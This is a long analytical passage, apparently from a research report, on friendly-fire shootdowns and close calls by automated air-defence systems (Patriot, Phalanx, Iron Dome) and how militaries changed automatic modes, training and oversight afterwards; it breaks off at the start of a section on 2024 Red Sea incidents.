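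It is less clear who knew about the misclassification. Hawley writes that users either did not hear about it or heard and did little. He also reviewed two decades of Patriot assessments by MANPRINT, the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it. None of the documents he found discussed whether operators could effectively supervise the automation or had enough training to do so. He counts this omission as a failure of his own profession, which makes the criticism more credible. Because of the omission, some senior leaders may have kept trusting automatic mode, since nobody had formally told them otherwise.

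*Machine Failing* largely agrees with Hawley, but Ding interviewed him and cites his work, so the two accounts are not independent. For separate evidence, Ding cites congressional auditors, who found that the Army went ahead with Patriot production even though tests had revealed major problems. This supports the view that the Army tolerated known defects, although the auditors' remark was not about friendly fire.

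### Did the missile threat leave any choice?

Commanders may have relied on automatic mode because ballistic missiles required it, whatever they thought of the close calls. The U.S. Army's 1997 manual, *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, instructed units to fight ballistic missiles in automatic mode because operators had very little time to decide. Hawley accepts this argument in the case of mass missile attacks, and objects mainly to using automation without regard to the situation.

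The 1997 instruction was also narrower than the 1987 manual's recommendation to use automatic mode in a war against large numbers of aircraft. It applied to ballistic missiles, where the case for speed was strongest, and this narrower scope could be a sign of calibrated trust. However, the instruction took effect once the computer had classified an object as a ballistic missile, and tests had shown that its classifications were sometimes wrong. An aircraft mistaken for a missile could therefore trigger the automatic response too.

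The switch to operator control during the Gulf War suggests that automatic fire was not strictly necessary even against Scuds. Operators presumably still relied on the computer to track targets and guide the interceptors, and the extra step may have caused them to miss some interceptions. But Patriot units judged at the time that a person could decide whether to fire.

The missile threat also cannot explain why the Army reduced training or left the classification problem unsolved. If crews had only seconds to catch an error, they needed more practice at recognising one. Overconfidence, perhaps together with tight budgets, explains these choices better. Hawley wrote in a 2007 report that the Army moved towards automatic control "by degrees" over 25 years, which fits the manuals better than his later account of a sudden change in 1991.

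The close calls probably did little to increase or reduce the Army's reliance on automatic mode. The Army preferred that mode before they happened, and its trust grew afterwards because of the Scuds it believed it had shot down. Historians would need a report of a near shootdown from 1991, and a commander's response to it, to show that such incidents reassured anyone. Records of how often batteries used automatic mode against aircraft before and after the war would also help, because the manuals show only what the Army told crews to do.

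## Patriot in 2003 and afterwards: two shootdowns, a near miss and their effects

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three allied airmen. Both times, the computer had reported an enemy missile, because Patriot's classification problem was still unsolved. Between the two shootdowns, the pilot of a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that was tracking the aircraft. Unlike the close calls of 1991, these incidents led to several inquiries. After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped letting Patriot crews decide when to fire. But the Army kept automatic mode for use against missiles and never carried out the most important training reforms that its own researchers proposed.

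### A Tornado classified as a missile

Patriot's task in the invasion was to stop ballistic missiles. Its crews were not assigned to shoot at aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary. But the crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

At 2:48 a.m. local time, a Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq began its descent towards Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer displayed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery sent an IFF query, received no reply, and fired. The interceptor hit the Tornado at almost 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and navigator.

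The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry. The board first considered the Patriot computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile, which were very broad because they covered many models from around the world. An ordinary descent towards an airfield could meet them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

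A working IFF reply would still have prevented the launch. The ground crew had checked the Tornado's IFF before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The IFF's power supply had probably failed without setting off a cockpit warning. The Patriot battery could send encrypted Mode 4 queries, but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. Loading those codes would have helped only if the Tornado could still reply in Mode 1.

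The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, and could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew therefore could not see the wider air picture, which might have shown them that the object was a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. Planners had increased the risk by setting the Tornado's return route without taking the Patriot batteries into account.

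The British board estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley, who later led an Army study of the shootdowns, put it at less than ten seconds. The two estimates may start from different moments, but the difference affects whether a better crew could have avoided the error. *Machine Failing* argues that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the computer. The board's evidence suggests otherwise, because it found that if the crew had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Waiting takes no special expertise, but it means accepting the risk that the missile is real, and the Army had trained its crews to fire early.

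According to the British account, people decided to launch, so Patriot was working as a semiautonomous weapon. In a 2011 letter to Armed Forces Journal, Hawley instead treats both shootdowns as failures of a system in automatic mode. The British account is probably more reliable on the Tornado shootdown, because the board had witness statements from both countries and the aircraft's data recorder.

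US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence. It concluded that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a release on DVIDS, the US military's news service. If a crew can follow every rule and still shoot down a friendly aircraft, punishing or replacing the crew will not prevent another case, so the rules, the software or the training would have to change.

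### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar

Two days after the Tornado shootdown, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot took it for an enemy missile system and fired at it, but nobody was hurt. *Machine Failing* reports that the pilot destroyed the battery, while Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* mentions only a radar.

This was certainly a close call, but it was the F-16's pilot who chose to fire on a friendly target. A radar lock alone does not show that the Patriot crew was about to launch. The incident is better evidence of how pilots felt about Patriot. The loss of the Tornado had given them good reason to fear it, and *Machine Failing* reports that they were afraid to fly in airspace it covered because its radars locked on to them so often.

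There is no sign that the near miss led anyone to restrict Patriot. Hawley's accounts of the war describe two friendly-fire incidents and omit the F-16 incident, and the Army study he led examined only the two shootdowns. The Defense Science Board, however, counted the F-16 incident as a third.

Official counts also omit at least one other possible close call. The Register (2004) quoted a witness who remembered a representative of Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, running in and shouting "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" If the story is accurate, a civilian may have stopped a mistaken launch that might well have led to a board of inquiry.

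### Launchers on standby, computer in automatic

Patriot units became more cautious after the Tornado shootdown, but the precaution they chose helped to cause the next shootdown. Patriot has a launcher status, separate from its automatic and semiautomatic modes, that sets whether the launchers can fire. Hawley reports that units put their launchers on standby and left the computer in automatic mode. The computer could then select a target, but the system couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before the system fired.

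On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk* when two Patriot batteries wrongly told a command centre that an Iraqi missile was approaching, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The tactical director, who controlled the batteries' fire from battalion level, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

According to Hawley, the tactical director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or forgot under pressure. The first launcher to become ready fired automatically. Patriot's newer interceptor, the PAC-3, destroys a target by colliding with it and uses its own radar to home in at the end of its flight. There was no ballistic missile to find, so the interceptor's radar locked on to White's aircraft. The crew may never have known they were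 shooting at an aircraft.

Standby was a poor safeguard because the same switch readied the launchers and allowed them to fire. To prepare for a real missile, a crew had to remove the only barrier to an automatic launch. Semiautomatic mode, or an engage hold on the suspicious track, would have kept the launchers ready while giving commanders the second look they wanted.

Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* gives a different version of the event. It cites a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, in which the computer recommended firing and the operator agreed "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". In that version, someone consciously approved the shot without checking, whereas in Hawley's, nobody realised they were approving one. The remedy is better training if the approval was unthinking and a better control if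 it was accidental. Hawley's version is more detailed and explains why the Army later replaced standby with a different control. He had also read the inquiry documents and talked to the investigators.

The public record does not settle the matter. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings because its commander had asked for a review of them, according to a Washington Post report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. In the published summary, the command said that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but it gave no details and did not explain the misidentification.

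Most specialists blame the false track on radar interference. When several Patriot radars stand close together and follow the same aircraft, their pulses can produce what looks like a ballistic missile's path. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, suggested in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) that the computers then matched these false targets with real aircraft nearby. He also said the interceptor should have searched only a small area around its predicted target. John Pike, a defence analyst, said the Army had never planned to use so many batteries so close together. CBS-11, a Texas television station with a news team in Kuwait, reported that Patriot produced hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. If that is right, crews or their procedures rejected nearly all of them, but not the one that led to the F/A-18 shootdown.

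The Army's board of inquiry recommended an official reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair. He argued that the board was judging with hindsight and that the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army had trained them to do.

### What the inquiries blamed

The Defense Science Board identified three weaknesses. Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Air defence systems did not share information well enough, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, Patriot's operating procedures were "largely automatic" and suited to heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile it engaged. The board wanted operators to have more control, which would require new software,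 displays and training.

Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory put more emphasis on the people involved. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the air defence centre at Fort Bliss, had asked for the study in 2004 because he wanted to know how to keep operators alert in a job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The team reported that autumn, and Hawley later summarised its findings in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Designers had automated every function they could without considering what that would demand of operators, which he calls "undisciplined automation". Crews had then relied too much on the automation. The team recommended giving operators real control over firing decisions and raising the level of expertise the Army required of them.

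The Army's own board was harsher about training. In passages Hawley quotes from its classified report, the board called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard" and criticised a "fascination with and blind faith in technology".

Hawley describes the crews' behaviour as automation bias. The term fits the F/A-18 case better than the Tornado case. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado may have been too trusting, but even a sceptical crew would have had almost no evidence that the computer was wrong. The aircraft did not answer the IFF query, the display showed a missile, and the crew had no link to the wider air picture. In the F/A-18 case, the Army board judged that there was enough evidence to abort the shot.

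Brookings suggests that automation was "likely sufficient on its own" to cause the Tornado shootdown. The British findings contradict this, since an IFF reply would have prevented the shootdown. They support the weaker claim that broad software criteria made a radio failure fatal. *Machine Failing* again blames the waterfall method, which Raytheon used to develop Patriot's software. That explains the poor classification criteria fairly well, but not why a battery went to war without its communications equipment.

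### How often did Patriot fire on its own side?

Hawley's 2007 report counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. He calls this 18 percent error rate unacceptable. His 2017 paper describes all 11 as "ballistic missile engagements", which is inaccurate because the computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile.

With so few cases, the rate is very uncertain. If each engagement had the same independent chance of being an error, an exact 95 percent interval for two errors in 11 would run from about 2 percent to about 52 percent. At the lower rate, two or more errors would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, and at the upper rate, two or fewer would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. Even this range may be too narrow, because crews changed their procedures between the shootdowns and the same faults could affect several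 batteries at once.

Other authors divide by different totals:

| Count | Rate | 95 percent interval | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 11 engagements (Hawley) | 18% | 2% to 52% | Errors among the targets Patriot fired at |
| 3 of 12 engagements (*Machine Failing*) | 25% | 5% to 57% | The same, plus the F-16 |
| 2 of 41,000 flights (from Defense Science Board figures) | 0.005% | 0.0006% to 0.018% | Shootdowns per coalition flight |

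The 25 percent figure is misleading because Patriot did not fire at the F-16. Breaking Defense calls the total of 11 the number of "launches", but that must be too low, since two interceptors hit the F/A-18 alone. One briefing to the Defense Science Board covered Patriot volleys numbered 2 to 15, which also suggests that crews fired more than 11 times.

The 18 percent figure depends heavily on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Patriot had engaged 90 ballistic missiles and made the same two errors, the rate would have been about 2 percent, but pilots would have been in no less danger. The rate per flight is a better measure of the risk to a pilot, but it is imprecise because many flights never came within Patriot's range and others passed several batteries. The board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare fault was likely to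 cause a shootdown eventually.

A commander choosing between automatic and semiautomatic mode would also need to know how often the computer mistook an aircraft for a missile and how often the crew caught the mistake. None of these sources provides the count of close calls needed to work this out. The same record could also support opposite attitudes. Vane thought the failure rate required an investigation, while the Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success" because it had engaged all nine missiles that threatened its assigned areas.

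### The Air Force takes over the decision to fire

Patriot belongs to the Army, but its units work under the Air Force's operational control. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force withdrew the units' authority to engage, even in self-defence. They could then fire only when the Air Force's controlling authority specifically approved the shot.

Hawley believes that this restriction "took Patriot out of the fight", because a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can obtain permission. Patriot did not fire again during the war, but Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles at it either, so nobody found out whether the arrangement would have worked. The falling threat also made the restriction less risky. By April 2003 the coalition controlled the skies, and commanders might have tightened the rules partly for that reason. Even so, the timing of the restriction and its extension to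 self-defence are strong evidence that the shootdowns prompted it, since the crew had fired at the Tornado under the self-defence rule.

The F/A-18 shootdown led to the strictest measure, although it killed one person and the earlier Tornado shootdown killed two. The Tornado shootdown led to an improvised precaution, and the F-16 incident, which killed nobody, had no visible effect on Patriot's rules. Commanders may have treated the first shootdown as bad luck and the second as a pattern. After the second, they also knew that their precaution had failed.

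The Air Force also had different interests from the Army, because Patriot might shoot down its pilots, while soldiers on the ground had the most to lose if Patriot failed to fire. A service that depended on Patriot for protection might have been slower to stop it from firing.

In his 2011 letter, Hawley predicted that after future accidents with armed robots, leaders would first be shocked and then impose rules that took the weapon out of use. He was generalising from Patriot, so Patriot cannot also be used to test his prediction.

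### What lasted and what faded

Closer oversight of firing decisions has lasted best. In 2017, Hawley wrote that the Air Force still held engagement authority for any Patriot shot and that the Army had added more checks to the chain of command that approves an engagement. He thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted that the computer could be wrong.

The Army also replaced the standby precaution with a feature called Weapon Safe, described in Armed Forces Journal. Launchers can stay ready, but the system will not fire until an operator explicitly agrees. This removes the flaw behind the F/A-18 shootdown, because readying the launchers no longer permits the system to fire. Hawley calls the feature "a step back from fully automated engagement operations". His 2011 article places the standby practice after both shootdowns, whereas his 2017 paper places it between them.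 Both can be right if some units continued the practice after it had failed.

The Army kept Patriot's automatic mode but limited its use. Army doctrine in force about 17 years after the Tornado shootdown, quoted by Brookings, allowed crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, "to reduce the risk of fratricide". In manual mode the computer detects and tracks targets, but a person decides whether to fire. Against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, crews could choose either mode and typically used automatic.

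This rule reduces the danger to aircraft that the computer recognises as aircraft, but on its own it would not have saved either aircraft that Patriot shot down in 2003. The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and reported a ballistic missile where the F/A-18 was flying, and these are the two kinds of target for which automatic fire remained normal. Preventing a repeat therefore depends on better classification, Weapon Safe, and whoever holds engagement authority.

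The Army has made some progress in connecting its isolated batteries. Army Times' *Latest variant of Patriot missile misfired in major test of command system* (2020) describes a 2020 test in which a new command network combined data from several radars into a single track for each target. Soldiers then used Patriot interceptors to destroy a cruise missile and a ballistic missile. Such a network could have given the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado the wider picture they lacked. It also automates another step by advising soldiers which interceptor to use. The Army can thus restrict automatic fire while automating more of the work that leads up to it.

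Training has improved in content, with crews now practising situations like those of 2003 and learning how to question the computer's classification. But Hawley found in 2017 that the courses were not substantially longer and still fell short of what research recommends for such a complex job. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

The most ambitious training reform was "deliberate practice", in which expert instructors take crews through realistic and increasingly difficult problems. Hawley's team and the Air Defense School tried it with an operational Patriot unit, and the trial went well. Units gained access to additional training equipment, but the Army did little to reorganise its teaching around the new method, which was the part of the reform Hawley had considered most important.

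Crew turnover also remained high. In 2011, Hawley wrote that operators need several years of full-time work just to become competent, but that the Army's personnel system reassigned them too soon. Two wars made the problem worse. Hawley repeated the complaint in 2017.

Hawley's 2007 report suggests why changes to equipment lasted longer than changes to training. When an Army test reveals a hardware fault, the programme manager must produce a "get well" plan, which an independent evaluator monitors. When a test reveals poor training, the evaluator can inform the responsible commands but cannot require them to act. After a 2006 test, Army evaluators concluded that Patriot required more of its operators than the training standard provided. The Pentagon's chief weapons tester reached the same conclusion after a later test, which Hawley cited in 2011.

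Hawley's two later accounts differ mainly in emphasis. In 2011 he stressed that the Army was "backing away (albeit slowly)" from fully automatic operation. In 2017 he acknowledged the extra oversight but was more troubled by the people providing it, and said he was less optimistic about automated weapons than he had once been. The Army had become less willing to let Patriot fire without permission, but it had not invested enough in operators who could tell when giving it would be a mistake.

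### Patriot practice in 2025 and 2026

Armed forces seldom publish their current rules of engagement, so the best guide to recent practice is the U.S. Army's 2020 manual. Under its procedures for a large theatre of war, the area air defence commander or a deputy gives permission to engage to an Army fire control officer, who relays it to the Patriot units. The manual still lists the engage hold among its fire control orders, which implies that automatic mode was still in use.

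It is less clear whether Patriot crews have regained the right to fire in self-defence. The manual says this right "is never denied", but the statement appears in a chapter about how ground combat brigades defend themselves against air attack, so it is weak evidence that the Air Force has lifted its 2003 restriction on Patriot.

The Army still relies heavily on Patriot against ballistic missiles. In June 2025, a small crew stayed behind to defend the nearly empty Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar against an Iranian attack. The War Zone's *Largest Patriot Missile Salvo In U.S. Military History* (2025) reports that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called their response the largest single launch of Patriot interceptors in US history. If the crew followed the doctrine that Brookings quotes, they probably fired in automatic mode. That would have been reasonable against a missile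 attack if few friendly aircraft were nearby, and it would not show that commanders had forgotten the 2003 shootdowns.

Patriot may have been involved in two later losses of friendly aircraft. In one, Ukraine lost an F-16 and its pilot in August 2024 while defending against a large Russian missile and drone attack. Mariana Bezuhla, a member of Ukraine's parliament, said that a Patriot had shot it down, but the Ukrainian air force did not confirm this at the time. Her claim is too uncertain for the loss to count as another Patriot shootdown.

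In the other case, air defences in Kuwait shot down three US F-15E fighters on the night of 1 March 2026, US time. All six crew members ejected safely. U.S. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses". The weapon could have been Patriot, which Kuwait has bought, or another system. Iran was attacking with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones at the time. In 2005 the Defense Science Board had warned that Patriot would one day have to fight missiles and aircraft simultaneously, and gave this as a reason for more human control. Air-defence crews have the least time to check targets during such an attack, when checking is most necessary because hostile and friendly aircraft are in the sky together.

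## Phalanx and Iron Dome: automatic defences after misfires

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had at most about a minute to decide. Crews of last-moment defences often have less. The US Navy's Phalanx gun fires at missiles in roughly the last mile of their flight, and Israel's Iron Dome intercepts rockets that militants launch from just across the border. Both have fired at things their users did not mean to hit. Commanders who believe they would otherwise be hit may keep automatic fire after a close call and change only where and when they switch it on.

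### What the operators control

In automatic mode, Phalanx uses its own radar to find fast objects approaching the ship, then tracks and fires at them without further approval. According to the naval history site Naval Gazing, it takes about three seconds to react to a new target and opens fire at 2,000 yards. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers that distance in about six seconds. An operator therefore has almost no chance to check a target once the gun has found it. The crew's main decision is whether to put the gun in automatic mode beforehand or leave it in standby, in which it searches for targets but does not fire.

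Iron Dome has a longer range than Phalanx and leaves more decisions to people. Its radar detects a launch, and its computer calculates where the rocket will land. It ignores rockets heading for open ground and can launch interceptors at the rest. Officers can adjust how sensitive the system is to possible threats, and crews can destroy an interceptor in flight. The War Zone's *Israel Admits Iron Dome Battery Shot Down One Of Its Own Drones* calls the system heavily automated, but Israeli accounts of its misfires mostly describe people deciding to fire, which made it a semiautonomous weapon on those occasions.

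### The *Stark*: a gun left on standby

An Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf on 17 May 1987. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, the officer on watch learned seven minutes before the first missile hit that the jet would pass within four miles. He put the Phalanx gun on standby only about a minute before impact. In automatic mode, the gun might have stopped both missiles, although they came in near the edge of its arc of fire and the gun had recently had maintenance problems.

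The crew had reasons to hold back. Iraq was almost an ally, its aircraft flew past US ships every day, and commanders wanted to avoid a political incident. An operator had also switched off the audible alarm for incoming missiles because, he said, it went off too easily. It is unclear whether the ship's equipment recognised the Exocets, but if it did, the alarm would not have sounded.

The United States then revised its rules for Gulf commanders and stressed that they did not have to wait for an enemy to fire first. The next year, the crew of the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they had mistaken for an attacking fighter.

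### The *Jarrett* and the *Yugiri*

On 25 February 1991, the Phalanx on the frigate USS *Jarrett* hit the battleship USS *Missouri* off Kuwait. The *Missouri* had released chaff, radar-reflecting material that lures missiles away from a ship. The *Jarrett*'s gun, two or three miles away and in automatic mode, fired a short burst at the chaff. The U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* reports the estimate of the *Missouri*'s former executive officer that four rounds struck the ship. One passed through a guest berth, but the burst injured nobody.

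Accounts differ about the threat the ships faced. The Pentagon places the burst during a real attack by an Iraqi Silkworm missile, which the British destroyer *Gloucester* shot down. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it that afternoon, hours after the Silkworm attack. In this version, another British destroyer mistook smoke from a burning oil well for a sign of a missile launch, and the *Missouri* released chaff against a nonexistent missile. The War Zone's version is more detailed, and the Pentagon's short summary could easily have merged two alarms on the same day.

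Both versions describe a machine error, since no one on the *Jarrett* chose the target. The Pentagon says only that the gun "malfunctioned", without explaining why. If a part failed, the Navy needed to repair it. If any Phalanx might have fired at chaff in that position, the Navy needed to keep its ships further apart or put their guns on standby when a nearby ship released chaff.

There is little public information about how the Navy responded. The Pentagon's account comes from a study of soldiers' exposure to depleted uranium, to which gun settings had little relevance. The study mentions no corrective measures, but the Navy may have taken some.

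The *Missouri*'s crew was already using automatic fire selectively before the *Jarrett*'s error, so the practice cannot be a lesson from it. When the Silkworm approached that morning, the crew switched the ship's four Phalanx guns from standby to automatic, and none of them fired.

Five years later a Phalanx shot down an aircraft, this time because of a human mistake. In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* was practising against a target towed by a US Navy A-6 during RIMPAC, a multinational exercise in the Pacific. The gun hit the A-6 instead, and both crew members ejected and survived.

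Initial suspicion fell on the gun. Japanese defence officials said its programming should have prevented it from shooting down the plane, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996). Four months later, Japan's investigation blamed two officers. The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reports that the gunnery officer ordered fire before anyone had contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and that the captain missed the mistake. The gun may still have selected the aircraft over the target once it was allowed to fire, but the reported findings concern only the officers.

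US and Japanese officials immediately stopped the ships from using live ammunition until the investigation was over. Japan also temporarily banned live ammunition in exercises, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. The downing of the A-6 may not have been the only reason, since a Japanese F-15 had accidentally shot down another F-15 seven months earlier, according to The Seattle Times' *Japanese Navy Shoots Down U.S. Military Jet By Mistake* (1996).

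Nobody is attacking the ships during an exercise, so a ban on live fire gives up little protection and doesn't show how Japanese captains would have set the gun in a war. Phalanx later gained infrared and optical cameras that help crews recognise friendly aircraft and allow the gun to engage surface targets, but there is no sign that the accident prompted this change.

### Iron Dome fires at gunfire

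On the night of 25 March 2018, Iron Dome batteries launched a salvo of interceptors at machine-gun fire from Gaza, although nobody had launched a rocket. Hamas was holding a military exercise there at the time. Ahronheim (2018), in *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction*, reported 10 interceptors, at about $50,000 each. Gross, in *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*, put the number at about 20.

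Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, the head of Israel's air defences, said there had been "neither a human nor technical error". The system had identified the gunfire as a ballistic threat to the community of Zikim, and the crew had five seconds to decide. Officers had made the system more sensitive because Palestinians were planning demonstrations at the border in the following weeks.

Haimovich was right in a narrow sense, because although the computer misidentified the gunfire, officers had knowingly accepted more false alarms to reduce the risk of missing a rocket. He also had a stake in this conclusion. BICOM, a British organisation that reports on Israel, said he was to lead the air force's inquiry himself.

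The Jewish Press quotes him calling the crew's decision "brave, sharp and professional" and saying that the system "was and is over-sensitive". He evidently saw no urgent need to lower its sensitivity. A similar misfire had occurred in November 2015, when Iron Dome fired an interceptor after gunfire inside Gaza. Ynet's *False alarm causes Iron Dome to fire interceptor missile* (2015) attributed that launch to recent upgrades that had made the system highly sensitive.

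False alarms continued after 2018. The Times of Israel's *IDF opens probe after rocket alarms ‘unnecessarily’ sound in Sderot, border towns* describes a later case in which troops set off sirens after detecting gunfire, a day after Iron Dome fired at an apparently misidentified drone. The military called the sirens unnecessary and opened an investigation, a less defensive response than Haimovich's. However, that response concerned the sirens and does not show that anyone changed Iron Dome's settings.

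After the 2018 launch, thousands of people ran to shelters and Israeli tanks fired at two Hamas positions, possibly because the army wrongly believed that Hamas had aimed at Israel. Gross adds that repeated false alarms could lead people to ignore real ones. But there is no report that the interceptors endangered a friendly aircraft, so the case provides little evidence of how commanders respond to nearly killing their own pilots.

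### A drone and an F-15 in May 2021

Two incidents during the May 2021 fighting are more informative. Militants in Gaza fired about 4,300 rockets in less than two weeks, while Israel carried out about 1,500 airstrikes, so Iron Dome had to operate while many Israeli aircraft were flying.

An Iron Dome battery shot down a Skylark, a small Israeli reconnaissance drone, and the military confirmed the loss. The broadcaster Kan 11 reported that a preliminary inquiry blamed human error (cited in The Jewish Press, 2021). The crew had followed its procedures in firing at a drone it had identified as hostile. The Skylark's operator, who belonged to the Artillery Corps, had not coordinated the flight with the Air Force and did not answer a query. In The War Zone's view, drones of this size very rarely carry IFF, so the crew had little other evidence that the Skylark was friendly.

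In the other case, an Iron Dome interceptor nearly hit an Israeli F-15. Israel Hayom's *Iron Dome missile almost hit Israeli F-15 during Gaza conflict* (2021) reports that the ground crew noticed the error and destroyed the interceptor seconds before impact. The pilots learned what had happened only after landing, when they found shrapnel damage.

Israeli television channels disagreed about the cause. Channel 12 reported that the interceptor was aimed at a rocket, then changed direction and locked on to the jet, according to Israel National News' *Iron Dome intercepts rockets over Ashkelon*. That would be a machine error. Channel 13 reported that the interceptor was fired at the F-15 deliberately, after someone or something mistook the jet for a rocket, according to The EurAsian Times' *IAF’ F-15 Fighter Jet Almost Shot-Down By Israeli Iron Dome*. If so, the crew may have shared the blame.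 The military called the incident "complex" in a statement that did not settle the cause.

In either version, human supervision worked after launch, because the Iron Dome crew aborted the interceptor in flight. The US Army's board of inquiry thought the Patriot tactical director should have done the same in 2003.

The Israeli military said it was investigating both incidents, but it does not appear to have published any final findings. Secrecy makes its response hard to trace. The State Comptroller of Israel (2025) audited the country's air defence but published only a notice that the audit took place. In March 2026 the comptroller revealed that he had sent the government another confidential report on air defence (*Following Operation Rising Lion, we submitted a highly confidential report*, 2026). Neither the audit nor the later report is known to cover misfires.

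Any changes the military made after 2021 did not stop the loss of drones. In the spring of 2024, Iron Dome shot down another Skylark near the Lebanese border. According to *Iron Dome’s new nemesis* (2024), the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's summary of a report in the Israeli newspaper Calcalist, the same unit had already lost several drones to misidentification. Crews had also fired at flocks of birds, and a senior officer explained that "when there is doubt, we launch".

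### Is lack of time the reason?

Israeli commanders kept Iron Dome ready to fire after these errors, but lack of time may not have been the main reason. The cost of each kind of mistake matters too. Let *p* be the probability that an object is a real threat, *M* the harm if a real threat gets through, and *F* the harm from firing at something harmless or friendly. Assuming the interceptor works, firing does less harm on average when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which means:

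*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a rocket that gets through would do 19 times as much harm as a wasted salvo, the crew should fire whenever the probability of a real rocket is above 5 percent, even though many launches will be at false alarms. If the object might instead be a friendly jet, and shooting it down would be as bad as letting the rocket hit, the threshold rises to 50 percent. Reaction time limits how much the crew can find out about that probability before deciding, but it does not change the threshold.

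For Phalanx, the shortage of time is probably decisive, because a crew cannot usefully investigate a missile six seconds away. In the Skylark losses, time seems to have mattered less than the fact that losing a small unmanned aircraft does little harm compared with letting an armed drone through. A small drone is much slower than a rocket, and in 2021 there was time to send its operator an inquiry, but the crew fired when no answer came.

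Cost also helps explain why Patriot faced stricter limits after its 2003 shootdowns. But the US Air Force was restricting another service's weapon. The Israeli Air Force runs both the Iron Dome batteries and the fighters, so its commanders are responsible for a downed jet as well as for a rocket that gets through.

There is less evidence that close calls change where and when forces use automatic fire. Haimovich said that Israel treats Gaza differently from its northern front, and his officers raised Iron Dome's sensitivity before expected unrest. The *Missouri*'s crew switched its guns to automatic when a missile approached. In both cases, they were responding to the threat rather than to errors by the weapon. The clearest restriction after a misfire was Japan's ban on live ammunition, which applied only to exercises.

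Choices made in advance may still be the most useful form of human control. The research organisation CNA (2018) argues that requiring a person to approve each shot is not enough protection, because people misidentify targets too. Misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. From 2009, the international force there shifted more of the work of protecting civilians to the planning stage, and CNA found that civilian casualties fell without any apparent harm to the force's missions.

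The 2018 launch fits this argument, because the decision to raise Iron Dome's sensitivity did more to cause it than anything the crew did in five seconds. But controlling a weapon through its settings requires someone to reconsider them after an error, and Haimovich gave no sign that he would.

Bode and Watts argue that failures of air defence systems have led to some tactical changes but no fundamental reassessment of whether more automation is desirable. This criticism is stronger for Iron Dome's use against drones than for Phalanx, which would be nearly useless against missiles if a person had to approve each burst. A stricter rule for firing on slow, unidentified drones might let more hostile ones through, but it would not weaken the defence against rockets, when crews have only seconds to act.

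## The Red Sea in 2024: the frigate Hessen and the cruiser Gettysburg

Two allied warships fired on friendly aircraft in the Red Sea in 2024. In February the German frigate *Hessen* shot at a US drone and missed. In December the US cruiser *Gettysburg* destroyed a US Navy fighter and almost hit another. Both ships were guarding against the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen that had been attacking ships with drones and missiles since late 2023. By all published accounts people decided on every launch, so both ships were using semiautonomous weapons. Nobody died, so both incidents count as close calls here, even though a fighter was destroyed. If armed forces learn from each other's close calls, the German incident should have made the American one less likely.

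### A drone saved by a faulty radar

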